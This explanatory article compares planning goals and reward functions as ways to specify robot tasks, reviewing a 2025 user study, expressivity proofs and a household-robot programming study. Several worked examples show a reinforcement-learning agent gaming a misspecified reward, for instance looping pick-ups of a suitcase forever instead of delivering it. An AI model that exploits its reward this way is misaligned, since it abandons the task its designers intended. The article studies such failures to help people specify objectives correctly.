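# Goals and reward functions compared: how accurately people specify each, and how each is interpreted

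## What a goal and a reward function each tell a machine

Before a machine can carry out a task of several steps, someone has to express the task in a form the machine can compute with. Two common forms are goals and reward functions. A goal is a list of facts that must hold when the task ends, and the machine works out how to bring them about. A reward function is a rule that assigns points to each action in each situation, and the machine looks for the behaviour that collects the most points. Goals come from automated planning, the branch of computer science that studies how to find sequences of actions. Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves its behaviour through experience. The word "objective" covers both.

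In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked the same participants to write both goals and reward functions for the same tasks, and did not find the advantage for goals that they expected. Most people would guess that goals are easier to get right, because people state goals to each other all day and hardly anyone gives out points for single actions. Researchers have rarely tested this. Scoring the participants' answers required a definition of a correct objective that fits both forms. The paper's definitions are simple enough to work through by hand, and one small example shows most of what can go wrong.

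### One task in both forms

A robot stands at A beside a suitcase. It should pick up the suitcase, carry it to B, put it down and then take a special "exit" action that ends the task. Five facts, each either true or false, describe this world: the robot is at A, the robot is at B, the suitcase is at A, the suitcase is at B, and the robot is holding the suitcase. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment.

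On the planning side, Rani and colleagues describe an action by three sets of facts. The preconditions must be true before the robot can act, the add effects become true, and the delete effects become false. Picking up at A requires that both the robot and the suitcase are at A; it adds "the robot is holding the suitcase" and deletes "the suitcase is at A". In symbols, action a turns state s into

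(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every fact in the goal. Facts that the goal leaves out may end up true or false. In the simplest version of planning, used here, the best plan is the shortest. For the goal "the suitcase is at B", the best plan is to pick up the suitcase, go to B and put it down, after which the robot exits.

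On the reward side, the setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the initial state, the probability with which each action leads from one state to another, a discount factor and the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state and the points depend only on the present state and action, never on what came before. In the suitcase world every action has a certain outcome, so all the probabilities are 0 or 1. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Rani and colleagues attach points to pairs of one fact and one action, and the points add up over all the facts that are true:

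R(s, a) = sum of R(f, a) over every fact f in s.

The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy maximises the discounted total reward, R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, computes this policy.

The reward function for the suitcase task needs only one non-zero entry, which gives 50 points for exiting while "the suitcase is at B" is true. The robot exits on its fourth action, after three steps of delay, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the target behaviour earns 50 × 0.9³ = 36.45, more than any other behaviour.

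The figure of 50 has no meaning by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a planning goal as a predicate that a state of affairs either satisfies or doesn't. A reward of 7, they argue, has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best. But Knox points out in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if all possible courses of action from a given state have the same length. In the suitcase task, their lengths differ. If 6 points are added to every action, the target behaviour earns 57.1, while wandering between A and B for ever earns 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60, so the robot would never exit.

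### What counts as correct

A plan and a policy are different objects, so Rani and colleagues compare the two forms through the traces that both produce, which are the sequences of states and actions that the machine goes through. Their four definitions take a domain (the facts, the actions and the starting state), an objective and a trace.

Definition 1 covers the specification problem. An objective is correct for a target trace if that trace belongs to an optimal solution of the problem formed by the domain and the objective. Otherwise the objective is misspecified. Other behaviours may be equally optimal, since the definition requires only "an optimal solution".

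Under Definition 2, which covers those ties, an objective is underspecified if other optimal solutions lead to other traces. Suppose two corridors of equal length join A and B, and the person wants the robot to use the left one. The goal "the suitcase is at B" is then correct but underspecified, because the route through the right corridor is just as short.

Definition 3 uses the size of an objective, which is the number of facts in a goal or the number of fact-action pairs with non-zero points in a reward function. An objective is overspecified if it is not underspecified and a smaller correct objective exists that is not underspecified either. The smaller objective has to meet this last condition because a reward function that gives zero points for everything has size 0 and makes all behaviour equally good. Without the condition, it would make every other correct reward function overspecified.

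Definition 4, the prediction problem, reverses the task. The person is given the objective and a trace, and has to say whether the trace belongs to an optimal solution.

The table applies the first three definitions to the suitcase task with a single corridor and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Objective | Best behaviour | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: suitcase at B | The target | Correct, smallest possible |
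| Goal: suitcase at B, robot at B | The target | Correct, overspecified |
| Goal: robot at B | Walk to B without the suitcase | Misspecified |
| Goal: suitcase at B, robot holding the suitcase | None exists | Misspecified |
| Reward: 50 for exiting with the suitcase at B | The target | Correct, smallest possible |
| Reward: the same, plus 5 for each pick-up | The target | Correct, overspecified |
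| Reward: the same, plus 10 for each pick-up | Pick up and put down for ever | Misspecified |
| Reward: 0 for everything | Anything | Correct, underspecified |

Rani and colleagues think overspecification can stop a machine from finding a solution that the person hadn't thought of. Underspecification is more worrying because it allows behaviour that the person didn't want.

### How each form typically fails

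A person who watches the robot might well write the goal in the fourth row, which lists both "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "the suitcase is at B", since both were true at some point and both seem important. But they can't be true together, because putting the suitcase down at B makes the second fact true and the first one false, and picking it up again does the reverse. No sequence of actions reaches a state that contains both, so the machine has no plan. "Holding the suitcase" is an intermediate fact, which becomes true during the task and is false again at the end. Rani and colleagues report that including such facts was the most common mistake in the goals their participants wrote.

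A reward function can express the same idea and still work. It can give the robot some points for picking up the suitcase and the 50 points for exiting with it at B, and the robot can earn both in the same trace. But the robot can also earn the pick-up points more than once.

Take 10 points for each pick-up and a discount factor of 0.9. Doing the task properly earns 10 at once and 50 three steps later, which comes to 10 + 36.45 = 46.45, or about 46.5. Alternatively the robot can stay at A and pick the suitcase up and put it down for ever. It then earns 10 on every second step:

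10 + 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.9⁴ + … = 10 / (1 − 0.81) = 52.6.

The loop earns more than finishing, so the suitcase never reaches B. At 5 points per pick-up, finishing earns 41.5 points and the loop earns 26.3. The two are equal at 8.55 points per pick-up, a number someone would be unlikely to reach just by thinking about moving suitcases.

The discount factor matters as much as the points. The 10-point version fails at a discount factor of 0.9 but works at 0.8, where finishing scores 35.6 and the loop scores 27.8. Knox has a simpler example, in which a machine chooses between a loop that gives 1 point and then 0, and one that gives 0 and then 2. The first is better when the discount factor is below 0.5, and the second is better when it is above 0.5. So a person who sets the points without knowing the discount factor hasn't fully specified the task.

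Knox also shows the mistake of rewarding the same progress repeatedly, using a grid of cells with one goal cell. If every step towards the goal cell gives a reward of 1, the total counts those steps, so a machine can keep increasing it by stepping back and approaching again without ever arriving. A reward of −1 for every step until arrival avoids this, because the total is minus the time taken.

The suitcase sums illustrate a general mechanism, not an error that Rani and colleagues observed. The agents in their scenarios could not get stuck in loops, which they list as a limitation of the study. Their experiment therefore left out one of the main ways reward functions go wrong.

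### Can one form replace the other?

Two propositions in the same paper compare goals with reward functions. Both suggest that reward functions are more powerful, but both need some care to interpret.

Proposition 1 is that some traces fit a reward function but no goal. For example, if the suitcase world had a third place, C, a person might want the robot to carry the suitcase from A to C and then to B, even though a corridor joins A and B directly. No goal can produce this detour, because every fact that is true at the end of it is also true at the end of the direct trip. The direct trip is one step shorter, so the shortest plan always skips C.

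For the other half of the proof, Rani and colleagues use the reward function that gives zero points for everything. All policies then tie, including the detour, so Definition 1 is satisfied. The argument is valid, but it proves very little about control. The same function is also "correct" for a robot that exits at once or abandons the suitcase at C, so it would not satisfy anyone who wanted the detour.

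A separate calculation shows that a reward function can single out the detour. Keep the 50 points for exiting with the suitcase at B, and add 6 points for the action "go to B" when the robot is at C. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct trip earns 36.45 and the detour earns 6 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.9⁴ = 37.67, more than any other behaviour. So the proposition has content in this case, but only a narrow range of bonuses works. At 4 points, the direct trip stays ahead, by 36.45 to 36.05. At 9 points, the robot does best to leave the suitcase where it is and pace between C and B for ever, which earns 42.6 against 40.1 for the detour.

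In this formalism, points attach to single facts and add up. If an action loses one point when fact f is true and one point when fact g is true, it must lose two when both are true, even if that is exactly when the person wants the action taken. If points could attach to whole states instead, a person could always specify the behavior they want by giving 0 to the wanted action in each state and −1 to any other.

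This adding up is a more serious problem for Proposition 2, which says that any correct goal converts directly into a correct reward function. The conversion gives a fixed positive number of points on exit for each goal fact that is true at that moment, and zero for everything else. Rani and colleagues call its validity straightforward, reasoning that the machine earns points only by exiting from a state that satisfies the goal, and that discounting makes it hurry. They are right when the goal has one fact, as with the 50-point function above.

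The argument fails when the goal contains two facts. The following counterexample is an independent check from outside their paper. Let the goal be "the lights are off" and "the suitcase is at B", with 1 point for each. The lights are off from the start, and B is now five moves away, so picking up the suitcase, carrying it to B and putting it down takes seven steps. A robot that exits immediately earns 1 because one goal fact is already true. A robot that delivers the suitcase and then exits makes both facts true but earns only 2 × 0.9⁷ = 0.96. The best policy is therefore to leave without touching the suitcase.

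More generally, exiting now with m of the n goal facts true beats finishing the task in k steps whenever m/n is larger than γᵏ. In the example, the conversion works only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.906. With five goal facts, four of them already true, γ would have to be above 0.969. Longer tasks require a γ even closer to 1.

The same formalism allows a fix. Exactly one of the facts about the robot's position is true at any moment, so assigning −1 to exiting for each position subtracts 1 from the reward for exiting, wherever the robot is. Exiting then earns 0 with one goal fact true and 1 with both, so the robot has no reason to leave early. For n goal facts, the penalty is n − 1. This makes the idea behind Proposition 2 work, but the table of points is longer and less obvious, which matters if a person has to write it.

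### What reward functions cannot express

Proposition 2 is a much weaker claim than the related reward hypothesis. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward that hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If it were true without conditions, the choice between goals and reward functions would be purely a matter of convenience.

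Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of traces. They proved that each way can define a task that no Markov reward function can express in some environment. In one example, a machine on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. The state records only the machine's position, so a Markov reward cannot depend on the direction it took before.

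In a second example, there are two states and two actions. The machine should use a different action in each state, and either arrangement is acceptable. Suppose a reward function makes both arrangements optimal. Then both actions must be optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is also optimal, which the task forbids.

This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, because Abel and colleagues set a far stricter requirement. They ask whether a reward function can make a whole set of policies best and all the others worse, whereas Rani and colleagues ask whether one target trace can be among the best. Some of the failures are also rather artificial. In one example, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the machine never reaches. But not all the failures are artificial. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time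 in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration, some of the sets couldn't be expressed by any reward function. The share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became more unlike each other.

They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then solves a set of linear inequalities that rank the acceptable policies above the others. This requires a complete model of the environment. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately while no single reward function works in all of them, so a reward function that works in one environment may fail in another.

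Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining a task by behaviour. They argue that if the goal is already a list of acceptable policies, little is left for intelligence to do. They define a goal as a preference between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and ask which preferences a Markov reward function can represent. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theory. The preference must rank any two options, must contain no cycles, and must not change when both options are mixed with the same third one. If one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be equally good.

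The fifth condition is new, and it concerns time. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t). Under all five conditions, and only then, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues as h takes the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Here the discount factor may differ from step to step, whereas the suitcase example uses a single fixed γ. The hypothesis holds for some goals and fails for others. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the conditions exclude, among others, goals with parts that the person regards as incomparable. If someone declines to rank two outcomes, rather than being indifferent between them, no reward function can express that person's goal.

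Planning goals are at the restrictive end of this scale. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) study preferences that depend only on a history's first and last states. The value of such a history is the difference between a number assigned to its last state and a number assigned to its first. A planning goal expresses nearly the same thing, apart from the planner's preference for short plans.

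Some tasks can't be specified by either a goal or a reward function because they require memory. One example is a task where the robot must pick the suitcase up and put it down twice at A, and then exit. The world is in the same state after the first round as after the second, so a policy that looks only at the current state either exits too early or never exits. A goal doesn't work either, because the final state is the same as the initial one and the shortest plan is to do nothing. Proposition 1 excludes such traces by requiring that no state repeats.

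The usual remedy is a reward machine, a small device with internal states that track progress through the task and determine how many points to give. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that it adds just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one, so that ordinary learning algorithms work again. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives a simple example in which an agent in a simulated office earns 1, 2 and 10 points for three sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in a fixed order.

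*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it determines whether the first formalism is at least as expressive as the second, meaning that in every finite environment the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more.

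Planning goals are not among the 17. The closest of them is linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "eventually the suitcase is at B" or "the lights are always off". A formula is either true or false of a trace, so where outcomes are certain, it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies from best to worse, as Markov rewards can. But it can express some rankings that neither Markov rewards nor reward machines can, because a tiny change in the policy can make its score jump, while under those two the score can change only by a tiny amount.

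Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They support the claim about expressiveness with proofs, at least for policies that depend only on the current state. They did not measure how hard each formalism is to optimise, so that part of the conclusion is a judgement, and they do not recommend a formalism for the same reason.

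## The 2025 experiment in which the same people wrote goals and rewards

Rani and colleagues recruited people online and tested how often they wrote goals and reward functions correctly, which can't be determined from proofs about what goals and reward functions can express. They presented the results at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2025.

They expected participants to write correct goals more often than correct reward functions, and to need more time and effort for the reward functions. They also expected people to underspecify objectives more often than they overspecified them. They note that researchers often treat it as self-evident that goals are easier to specify, and cite as their example an earlier paper that Sreedharan himself wrote with Malek Mechergui.

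A pilot with three people, who talked aloud while they worked, went as expected. Their comments included "This one is fun, like playing" about the goals and "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this" about the reward functions.

### Three small worlds and two forms to fill in

The experiment used three domains. In the navigation domain, a robot picks up a suitcase and drops it off elsewhere in a small workspace. In the pick-and-place domain, the task is to stack blocks on a table in a certain arrangement. In the driving domain, a car picks up a passenger and drops them off, and has to charge its battery to finish the job. Each domain had about six or seven facts and four or five actions, including "exit".

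Participants in the main study went through all three domains in random order and wrote both a goal and a reward function in each. Some started with goals and others with reward functions. A short video lesson introduced each type of objective by showing a simple behaviour and an objective that produces it. The goal video listed the facts to achieve next to the facts that were currently true, and the second list changed as the robot moved. The reward video showed a table of points and added the robot's points to a running total. To keep the language simple, the survey used "facts" for goals and "scores" for reward functions.

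In the test, participants watched a video of a behaviour and wrote an objective for it. For a goal, they stated which of the six or seven facts the robot should achieve. For a reward function, they filled in a table with one cell for each pair of a fact and an action. The table had 24 to 35 cells, most of which could stay at zero.

Rani and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them $18.50 an hour. All gave English as their native language. Fifteen people took part in the main study and produced 45 goals and 45 reward functions in total. "Non-experts" is a slightly loose description of them, since five had taken a course in AI, seven had taken one in computer science, and three rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert. The paper has no separate accuracy figures for participants with this background.

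There were two follow-up studies. The highlighted-video study repeated the main study with five people and added animations that showed which facts became false. The states-only study had 15 people, who each did one task in the navigation domain. They gave points for facts that became true, regardless of the robot's action, so they had far fewer numbers to fill in.

### How the grading worked

Rani and colleagues compared each participant's goal with a list of the correct facts for that video. They counted a goal as wrong if it left out a necessary fact, and as correct but overspecified if it added an unnecessary fact that was true at the end.

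For reward functions, they computed what the machine would do. Value iteration starts by giving every state a provisional value. It then keeps replacing that value with the best total available from the state:

V(s) ← the largest value of R(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a,

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Once the values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one that gives the largest value. Following these actions from the initial state produces a trace. If the trace matched the video, the reward function was correct. If it was correct but other traces were equally good, it was underspecified.

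A mistake that makes a goal wrong can leave a reward function correct. Adding "the robot is holding the suitcase" to the suitcase goal makes it impossible to achieve. Giving points for picking up the suitcase does no harm if the robot can pick it up only once, because the best behaviour is still to pick it up, deliver it and exit, whether the pick-up earns 1 point or 1,000. Two participants who both think the pick-up matters may understand the task equally well, but only the one who expresses it in points is marked correct.

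The paper gives no value for the discount factor used in grading the rewards, although the best behaviour can depend on it. The lesson also showed points adding up equally, while the value iteration used for grading gives later points less weight, so a participant could in principle do the sums exactly as taught and still be marked wrong.

### What participants got right

In the main study, participants wrote 17.8% of the goals correctly and 46.7% of the reward functions. Rani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The follow-up studies produced near or exact ties.

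| Study | Answers in each form | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45, from 15 people | 8 (9% to 31%) | 21 (33% to 61%) |
| Highlighted videos | 15, from 5 people | 11 (48% to 89%) | 10 (42% to 85%) |
| States only | 15, from 15 people | 10 (42% to 85%) | 10 (42% to 85%) |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The ranges in brackets, which are not in the paper, are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from those counts. They show roughly how far the true rate could be from the observed one. They are probably too narrow for the main study and the highlighted-video study, because they treat three answers from one person as if they came from three people.

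In the main study, only two goals and one reward function were minimal, meaning as small as possible. Another six goals and 16 reward functions were correct but overspecified, and four reward functions were correct but underspecified. In the follow-up studies, every correct answer was overspecified.

So people did not mostly underspecify, as Rani and colleagues had expected. But the grading made that outcome likely. Incomplete goals counted as wrong, so no goal could be classed as "correct but underspecified". A correct reward function can need only one non-zero cell, as in the suitcase task, so almost anyone who fills in the table naturally will overspecify.

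### Whether the gap in accuracy is real

The paper reports statistical tests for workload and time, but none for accuracy. The published counts allow a rough one.

Each person wrote a goal and a reward function for the same video, so the answers can be compared in pairs. An exact McNemar test uses only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the goal was correct. There were 13 more correct reward functions than correct goals, so only the reward function was correct in b + 13 pairs. The paper doesn't give b, but it can't be more than 8, the total number of correct goals. If the goal and the reward function were equally likely to be the correct answer in each of these pairs, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0002 if b is 0 and 0.024 if b is 8. This p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for every possible b.

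This analysis still treats the 45 pairs as independent, even though each person contributed three of them. Comparing people instead of answers avoids that problem. The average participant got 1.40 of three reward functions right and 0.53 of three goals, a difference of 0.87. With 15 people, a paired t-test on this difference is significant at the 0.05 level if the standard deviation of the individual differences is below about 1.56. The standard deviation could be larger only if participants varied enormously, with some much better at reward functions and others much better at goals. That seems unlikely, so the higher accuracy for reward functions in the main study was probably not just luck.

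The lead is less secure under stricter marking. The four underspecified reward functions counted as correct, but so would a table full of zeros. The paper doesn't describe the four answers, so they may have been nearly right or nearly empty. Without them, reward functions lead by 17 to 8. The McNemar test then gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.11, depending on b, and the test on people is significant only if the standard deviation is below about 1.08. Chance could then reasonably explain the gap, although there is still no sign that goals are easier.

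The goals could also have been graded more generously. Leaving out a fact usually allows a shorter plan, which makes the goal misspecified by the paper's own definition. But sometimes the shortest plan stays the same length, and the grading still marked the goal wrong even though it is correct but underspecified by that definition.

It is hard to tell how many goals this could affect, because the paper's results table and text conflict. The table labels all the wrong answers in the main study "Incorrect because gave subset", which would mean that all 37 wrong goals were incomplete. In the text, however, Rani and colleagues write that the most frequent mistake was to include intermediate facts, and that 75% of the incorrect goals had incorrect facts added and "0.027%" had facts left out.

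The 0.027% figure is probably a fraction with a stray percent sign and refers to one goal, since 1 divided by 37 is 0.027 and no share of 37 answers can be 0.027%. The remaining goals, about a fifth, may have contained both mistakes. If this is right, the label in the table is wrong, and generous marking would change at most one goal from wrong to correct, because a goal that includes an intermediate fact is wrong regardless of what it leaves out.

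### Why the goals improved in the follow-up studies

Participants in the main study saw the robot pick up the suitcase, which made "the robot is holding the suitcase" true, but they may not have noticed that it was false again by the end. The highlighted-video study was designed to make this change visible, and goal accuracy rose from 17.8% to 73.3%.

The animations could have helped this much because they showed participants which facts had become false. Participants could then copy down the other facts and get full marks without thinking about which ones mattered. This strategy works because if any goal is correct for a trace, the list of all the facts that are true at the end is also a correct goal. Every plan that achieves the full list also achieves the shorter goal, so it can't take fewer steps than the target behaviour. All 11 correct goals in this study were overspecified, which fits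 that strategy, but the paper doesn't list the facts they contained, so this explanation is a guess.

Only five people took part, and they did not closely match the original 15. All five had at least attended college, whereas six of the 15 had not gone beyond high school. Still, the 15 wrote only eight correct goals in the main study, so at most two of them can have got all three right. Five people from the same pool would be unlikely to average 2.2 out of 3, so the videos probably did make a difference.

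Rani and colleagues conclude that the extra information makes the two forms equal. The data provide much stronger evidence that goals improved relative to reward functions than that the two are now equal. They differ by only one answer, but an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points in favour of reward functions to 39 points in favour of goals.

The states-only study tested a different explanation, that the actions in the table had helped people write reward functions. People who think of a task as a series of steps can give points to each step, but not if they can only give points to states. Participants got 66.7% of the goals and 66.7% of the reward functions right. Rani and colleagues take this tie as evidence that actions had helped, and that writing reward functions over states alone is harder.

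Reward functions lost their lead because goal accuracy improved by 49 points. If actions helped people write reward functions, reward-function accuracy should have fallen when the actions were removed. Instead, it was 20 points higher than in the main study and exactly the same as in the highlighted-video study, both of which included actions.

The highlighted-video study is evidence against a more careful version of the argument, which is that something made the whole states-only study easier and that reward functions would have improved as much as goals if they had still included actions. Reward functions did include actions in the highlighted-video study, but they improved by only 20 points while goals improved by 56, and reward functions again lost their lead.

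People wrote better goals in the states-only study, but it isn't clear why, since the change concerned the reward functions. The study used only the navigation domain, which may have been the easiest of the three. Its participants were a different group, and they had one task instead of three, so they had less time to get tired. They may also have seen the improved videos. The paper doesn't report accuracy for each domain, so readers can't compare the states-only study's navigation goals with the main study's. Researchers would have to show everyone the same videos and randomly assign people to one of the two tables to find out whether actions help.

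The lessons before the test may also have mattered. In the paper's illustration of a reward lesson, the robot earns 50 points if it exits while holding the suitcase. A correct reward function in the suitcase task also gives points for exiting when the right facts hold, so participants could have used the example as a template. If the goal lesson showed the same behaviour, it presented "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a correct goal. Including that fact is a mistake when the robot in the test video puts the suitcase down, but some participants may have made this mistake by repeating what they had just learned.

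### What people preferred

Participants much preferred goals to rewards, even though they wrote fewer goals correctly. In the main study, 13 of 15 people (86.7%) found goals easier to specify, and 11 (73.3%) found them more intuitive.

Rani and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate six aspects of a task, here from 0 to 20. The original procedure in NASA's manual combines the six ratings into one score, weighted by how much each aspect mattered to the person. The paper reports the ratings separately and uses "cognitive load" in the text to mean the rating for mental demand. The table gives the value for goals first and the value for reward functions second. An asterisk marks differences with a reported p-value below 0.05.

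| Measure | Main study | Highlighted videos | States only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 9.4 / 12.7* | 9.7 / 10.9 | 6.6 / 9.1* |
| Time pressure | 9.2 / 11.0* | 9.4 / 10.2 | 5.2 / 7.9* |
| Effort | 9.9 / 12.3* | 8.1 / 10.3* | 7.7 / 8.1 |
| Frustration | 7.7 / 9.7* | 7.0 / 10.5* | 4.4 / 6.1 |
| Own performance | 14.2 / 10.2* | 11.7 / 7.3* | 16.5 / 12.8* |
| Seconds per task | 82 / 149* | 93 / 167* | 84 / 120* |

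The sixth aspect, physical demand, showed no clear difference in any of the studies.

The main study's tests use 44 degrees of freedom, which treats the 45 pairs of ratings as independent, although 15 people gave three pairs each. In the worst case, each person's three differences would be identical, leaving only 15 independent observations. The differences in mental demand, own performance and time would still pass the 0.05 threshold, but those in effort, frustration and time pressure would not. The states-only study doesn't have this problem, because each person did one task, and it also shows the differences in mental demand, own performance and time, so these three are fairly solid.

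A high number in the participants' ratings of their own performance could mean either success or failure. On the standard questionnaire, the performance scale runs from "good" at the low end to "poor" at the high end, while the other five scales run from low to high. NASA warns in the manual that this order has confused some people. In *Tipping the Scales*, a dissertation on the questionnaire's design, Taylor (2026) also found that the reversed scale contributes to confusion and wrong responses. If the participants used the standard scale correctly, ratings of 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for reward functions would mean they knew they were doing worse with goals.

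High performance ratings probably meant success, although the paper doesn't state the direction of the scale. In the separate study on predicting behaviour, participants got more than nine in ten answers right and rated their performance at 17.3 for goals and 15.4 for reward functions. On the standard scale, where high numbers mean failure, those ratings would mean that participants thought they had failed badly at a task they also rated as easy. If high numbers meant success, people in the main study felt more successful with goals, even though they got less than a fifth of them right.

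The described procedure doesn't include showing people what their objectives would make the machine do, so nothing in it would have corrected that impression. Outside a survey, they would often find out quickly. A planner given an unachievable goal can report that no plan exists, and the person can try again. A wrong reward function still produces some behaviour, and the person has to watch that behaviour to notice the mistake. The experiment measured only first attempts, so it doesn't show which form gets people to a correct objective sooner when they can revise it.

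Dividing the average time per answer by the share of correct answers gives a rough combined measure of speed and accuracy. In the main study, this comes to about 460 seconds per correct goal and 320 per correct reward function, so reward functions took longer to write but less time per correct answer. With the highlighted videos, the figures were about 130 seconds for goals and 250 for reward functions, and in the states-only study they were about 125 and 180. So once people can avoid the mistake with intermediate facts, goals are no more accurate than reward functions but considerably quicker to write. These figures are calculated from averages, and those for the highlighted videos again come from five people.

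### How far the result reaches

Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Each action's outcome was certain, and the worlds were small enough for participants to go through all the facts. They warn that larger or less predictable tasks might give different results, and that tasks this simple may hide difficulties people would otherwise have. Participants took the survey online, so the researchers could not control tiredness, time of day or surroundings.

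The lack of loops probably made reward functions, in particular, easier to get right. Someone who gives points for picking up the suitcase is rewarding a means as though it were an end. This was mostly harmless in these domains, and may partly explain why 16 of the 21 correct reward functions in the main study were overspecified. In other environments it can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which rewarding the means even slightly makes the machine perform very badly by the person's real standard. If loops had been possible, some of the reward functions that counted as correct might have failed. Goals would not have had this problem, since a shortest plan never loops.

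The interface might account for some of the extra effort that reward functions took. A table with up to 35 cells looks more daunting than a list of seven facts. The time difference between the two forms also fell from 67 seconds in the main study to 36 seconds in the states-only study, which had no table. Rani and colleagues suggest that better interfaces could let people write reward functions more intuitively.

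A later proposal lets people build a reward function without choosing the numbers themselves. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts from a task described in ordinary language and guides non-experts through breaking it down into basic objectives and measurable outcomes. An algorithm then selects the outcomes that should earn or lose points, and the person's answers to questions about their preferences determine how many. The paper does not repeat the comparison with goals.

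The paper links to a public repository with the code and an example of the survey, which should make the experiment fairly easy to repeat with more people. No replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

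## Household robot programming with 409 participants

Rani and colleagues measured only first attempts. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people could run their programs in a simulated house before submitting them. With the interface that asked only for goals, 59.9% of the programs were correct, compared with 17.8% of the goals in Rani's main study. But the two studies also differ in several other ways, including what happens when a person adds one goal too many.

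### Four ways to program the same robot

The simulated robot was a TIAGo, which has wheels and an arm. It worked in a house with a kitchen, a bedroom, a playroom and a porch. Each participant used one of four interfaces to build programs by dragging blocks together on screen.

With step sequences, people listed actions in order and could add loops and conditions. With if-then rules, they wrote statements such as "if I arrived at the kitchen, then pick up the toy". In the goal-only interface, they stated what should be true, and the software worked out the actions. In the full interface, they stated goals and also had to list every action the robot might need and every feature of the world it should take into account.

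Ayalew and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific. About a third had some programming experience, and 7.6% had some experience with reinforcement learning. Everyone took a written tutorial with a quiz, built some sample programs with guidance, and then did three of ten tasks, chosen at random. This took 70 minutes on average. The simplest task was to send the robot from the bedroom to the kitchen. One of the harder ones was to keep it in the kitchen while avoiding a person who wandered around the house.

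Of the 474 people who finished, the researchers excluded 12 who failed an attention check and 53 who submitted empty programs. An empty program may mean someone gave up. If more people gave up with one interface, excluding them makes that interface look better than it was. The paper doesn't give the number of empty programs for each interface.

### How priorities became rewards

Both goal interfaces used reinforcement learning, so they needed a reward function. *Supporting End Users in Defining Reinforcement-Learning Problems for Human-Robot Interactions*, an earlier paper by Zhao, Littman and colleagues, whose team overlapped with this one, proposed letting people assign the reward values themselves and revise them after watching the trained robot. Ayalew and colleagues did not ask users for numbers, reasoning that even experts struggle to choose good rewards and that numbers might overwhelm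 everyone else.

People gave each goal a high, medium or low priority. The software assigned 5, 3 or 1 points to every state that satisfied the goal and computed the robot's behaviour using value iteration with a discount factor of 0.92. Ayalew and colleagues thought three levels were enough for a home, where a person usually has a few main goals and perhaps some secondary ones.

One of the ten tasks was to move a toy to the playroom from a room that changed with every run. In the goal-only interface, a person could solve it as follows:

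1. Drag an "and" block into the high-priority slot.
2. Attach "I am in the kitchen" to one side and change "kitchen" to "playroom" in a menu.
3. Attach "a toy is in the room" to the other side.
4. Press "Run Program" and watch the robot.

Every state with both the robot and the toy in the playroom is now worth 5 points. The program has no steps for searching, picking up or carrying, because value iteration computes those. With step sequences, the person would have to program the robot to check the rooms for the toy.

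The goal has to include "I am in the playroom" because the robot senses only the room it is in and remembers nothing from earlier steps. It can't check from the kitchen whether the toy is in the playroom.

The numbers assigned to goals begin to matter when there are two goals. In the tutorial, coffee and mail start on the porch, and the robot should bring the coffee to the kitchen first so that it doesn't get cold. The solution gives high priority to "I am in the kitchen and there is coffee in the room" and medium priority to the same goal with mail in place of coffee. Ayalew and colleagues told participants that the robot would try to achieve its goals "as quickly and as often as possible", which suggests that it collects points at every step it spends in a rewarded state.

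On that assumption, a robot that stays beside the coffee for ever earns 5 / (1 − 0.92) = 62.5 points. Fetching the mail means two steps without points, one step back in the kitchen worth 5, and then 8 points per step once the mail is down:

5 × 0.92² + 8 × 0.92³ / (1 − 0.92) = 82.1.

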